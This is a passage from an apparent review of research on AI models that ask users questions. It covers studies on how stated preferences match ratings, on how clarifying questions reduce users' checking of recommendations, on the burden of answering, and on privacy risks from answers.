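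The test cases should also be less similar to the earlier ones. Ellis and Huang made their new lotteries partly by changing the old ones slightly, which probably helped the predictions based on choices. Another test some days later would show whether the answers reflected a lasting preference.

### What people say matters and what they reward

People who set up a chatbot often describe what they want in general terms, such as "accurate" or "creative". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the original PRISM data to test whether such statements match the answers people rate highly. The 1,396 participants in the analysis had rated the importance of seven qualities, including factual accuracy, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 responses, usually comparing four responses to the same prompt.

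Length was the feature most strongly linked to the ratings, though it was not among the seven qualities in the survey. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Responses with refusals or disclaimers scored lower, and the survey didn't cover those either.

Whether stated priorities matched the ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, and of cautious phrases for safety. By these measures, people who said a quality was important didn't reward it noticeably more than others did.

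The researchers then judged each response by other participants' opinions of the model that had written it. By this measure, what people said they valued did match what they rewarded. People who prioritized creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. The average link was 0.93, compared with 0.08 for the text features. Most of the text features were poor measures of what readers noticed, so relying on them would have exaggerated the gap between what people say and what they reward. The researchers added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it is less conclusive than a planned test.

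Stated wishes also matched the ratings when they were specific. People who had asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations gave less weight to length, but the effect was modest. For someone one standard deviation further towards asking for short answers, the bonus for length would fall from about 5.6 points to 4.8, so this person would still tend to rate longer answers higher. Most of the answers were short, with a median of 57 words, and the same person might well prefer the shorter of two long answers.

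Participants' stated priorities and earlier comments did little to help predict their individual choices. A general model that knew nothing about a participant's priorities ranked 65.8 per cent of response pairs correctly. Adding the stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and adding earlier comments about features such as length raised it by 0.13 percentage points, whereas using a better general model raised it by 1.11 points. However, each participant had only about six conversations, and their comments were not answers to questions designed to reveal their preferences.

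The results suggest that asking "Do you want a short answer?" could be more useful than asking "How important is clarity to you?" OPEN's users also had trouble with general statements, since their own rankings of topics predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. Chen and colleagues propose testing specific questions about features such as length against the choices people make afterwards.

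### Being asked makes people check less

Zheng and colleagues found that a question can also make people read the answer that follows less carefully. Their experiment used six everyday scenarios: buying earbuds for cycling, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a dinner for friends. Each scenario involved three smaller decisions, each with a fixed requirement and a preference left open.

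The researchers prepared one question for each smaller decision, 18 in all. Each scenario had three questions, and the assistant asked half of the participants two of them. Each question offered two options, each with an advantage and a drawback. One faulty recommendation for the smart lock met the participant's wish to install it themselves, but the lock would arrive a week after the deadline.

Participants could find these planted mistakes by comparing the recommendation with the instructions, which stayed on the screen.

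| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Planted mistakes that participants pointed out (%) | 38 | 30 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the difference in mistakes pointed out. The questions had the largest effect on the parts they covered. People accepted the recommendation 60 per cent of the time when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent of the time when it was in the other part, close to the 39 per cent among people who had answered no questions.

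Participants in the two groups reported about the same level of trust in the assistant, so over-trust doesn't seem to explain this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a question makes people feel that a particular part of the task has been dealt with. Seeing their own answer reflected in that part may have strengthened the feeling.

The questions also didn't make people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. People accepted more of both, and the gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. The harm therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one recommendation in ten were wrong and these rates stayed the same, then out of every 100 recommendations, people would accept about 14 more correct ones and one more wrong one. That could be a good trade for earbuds, but one more mistake could matter a great deal in a medical decision.

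Intending to check an assistant's work does little to protect users from its mistakes. Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. Even when participants later said they had noticed the mistake, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 per cent of cases. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants more thoroughly check the parts they have asked about, and show users which requirements they have checked.

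### The burden of answering

The same experiment suggests that a few easy questions are not much of a burden. Only 17 per cent of those who answered them agreed that doing so took extra effort, and they rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. They also spent 46 seconds less per scenario reading and evaluating the recommendation. If answering two questions takes less time than that, the questions save time overall, although some of the saving comes from checking the recommendation less.

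But these were paid participants who only had to pick between two options. The evidence is less favourable when the task is longer or needs more thought. Gröner and Chiou saw signs of fatigue among people who edited ten summaries. CollabLLM's users complained about repeated questions, and people using the picture-describing model stopped after about three answers per picture when given the choice. A system that asks two quick questions and then makes a suggestion is probably safer than one that starts with a long interview.

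### Answers that reveal more than the user intended

The loss of privacy is harder to measure, because an answer can reveal things the question wasn't about. A reader asked about hobbies might mention choir practice on Sundays or a sport they gave up after an operation. The system then has a clue about the reader's religion or health, even though its only task was to choose an article.

Li and colleagues raise this concern about GATE, citing psychological research on "thin slicing", which found that small amounts of information about someone can sometimes predict a wider range of personal characteristics. They didn't measure how much their transcripts revealed, and they say further work is needed to show whether the risk is greater with GATE than with written prompts.

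In the survey study VISTA, a handful of answers predicted people's views, including those on religion and politics, almost as well as a whole questionnaire did. A system that learns more from a few questions can also infer more about subjects the user never agreed to discuss.

People seem to care how a system gets its information about them. Kirk and colleagues asked their participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalising AI. Methods that use stated preferences or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographic details averaged 53. Participants rated inferences from psychological characteristics or physical responses among the least acceptable.

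A questioning system can fall into both categories. The user chooses to answer a question about hobbies, but may not know that the system also uses the answer to guess their income or politics. Showing users these guesses would let them object. The system could also keep a short list of preferences and delete the conversation. A list such as "likes choral music, no sport" is enough to recommend articles, and it leaves out the operation.
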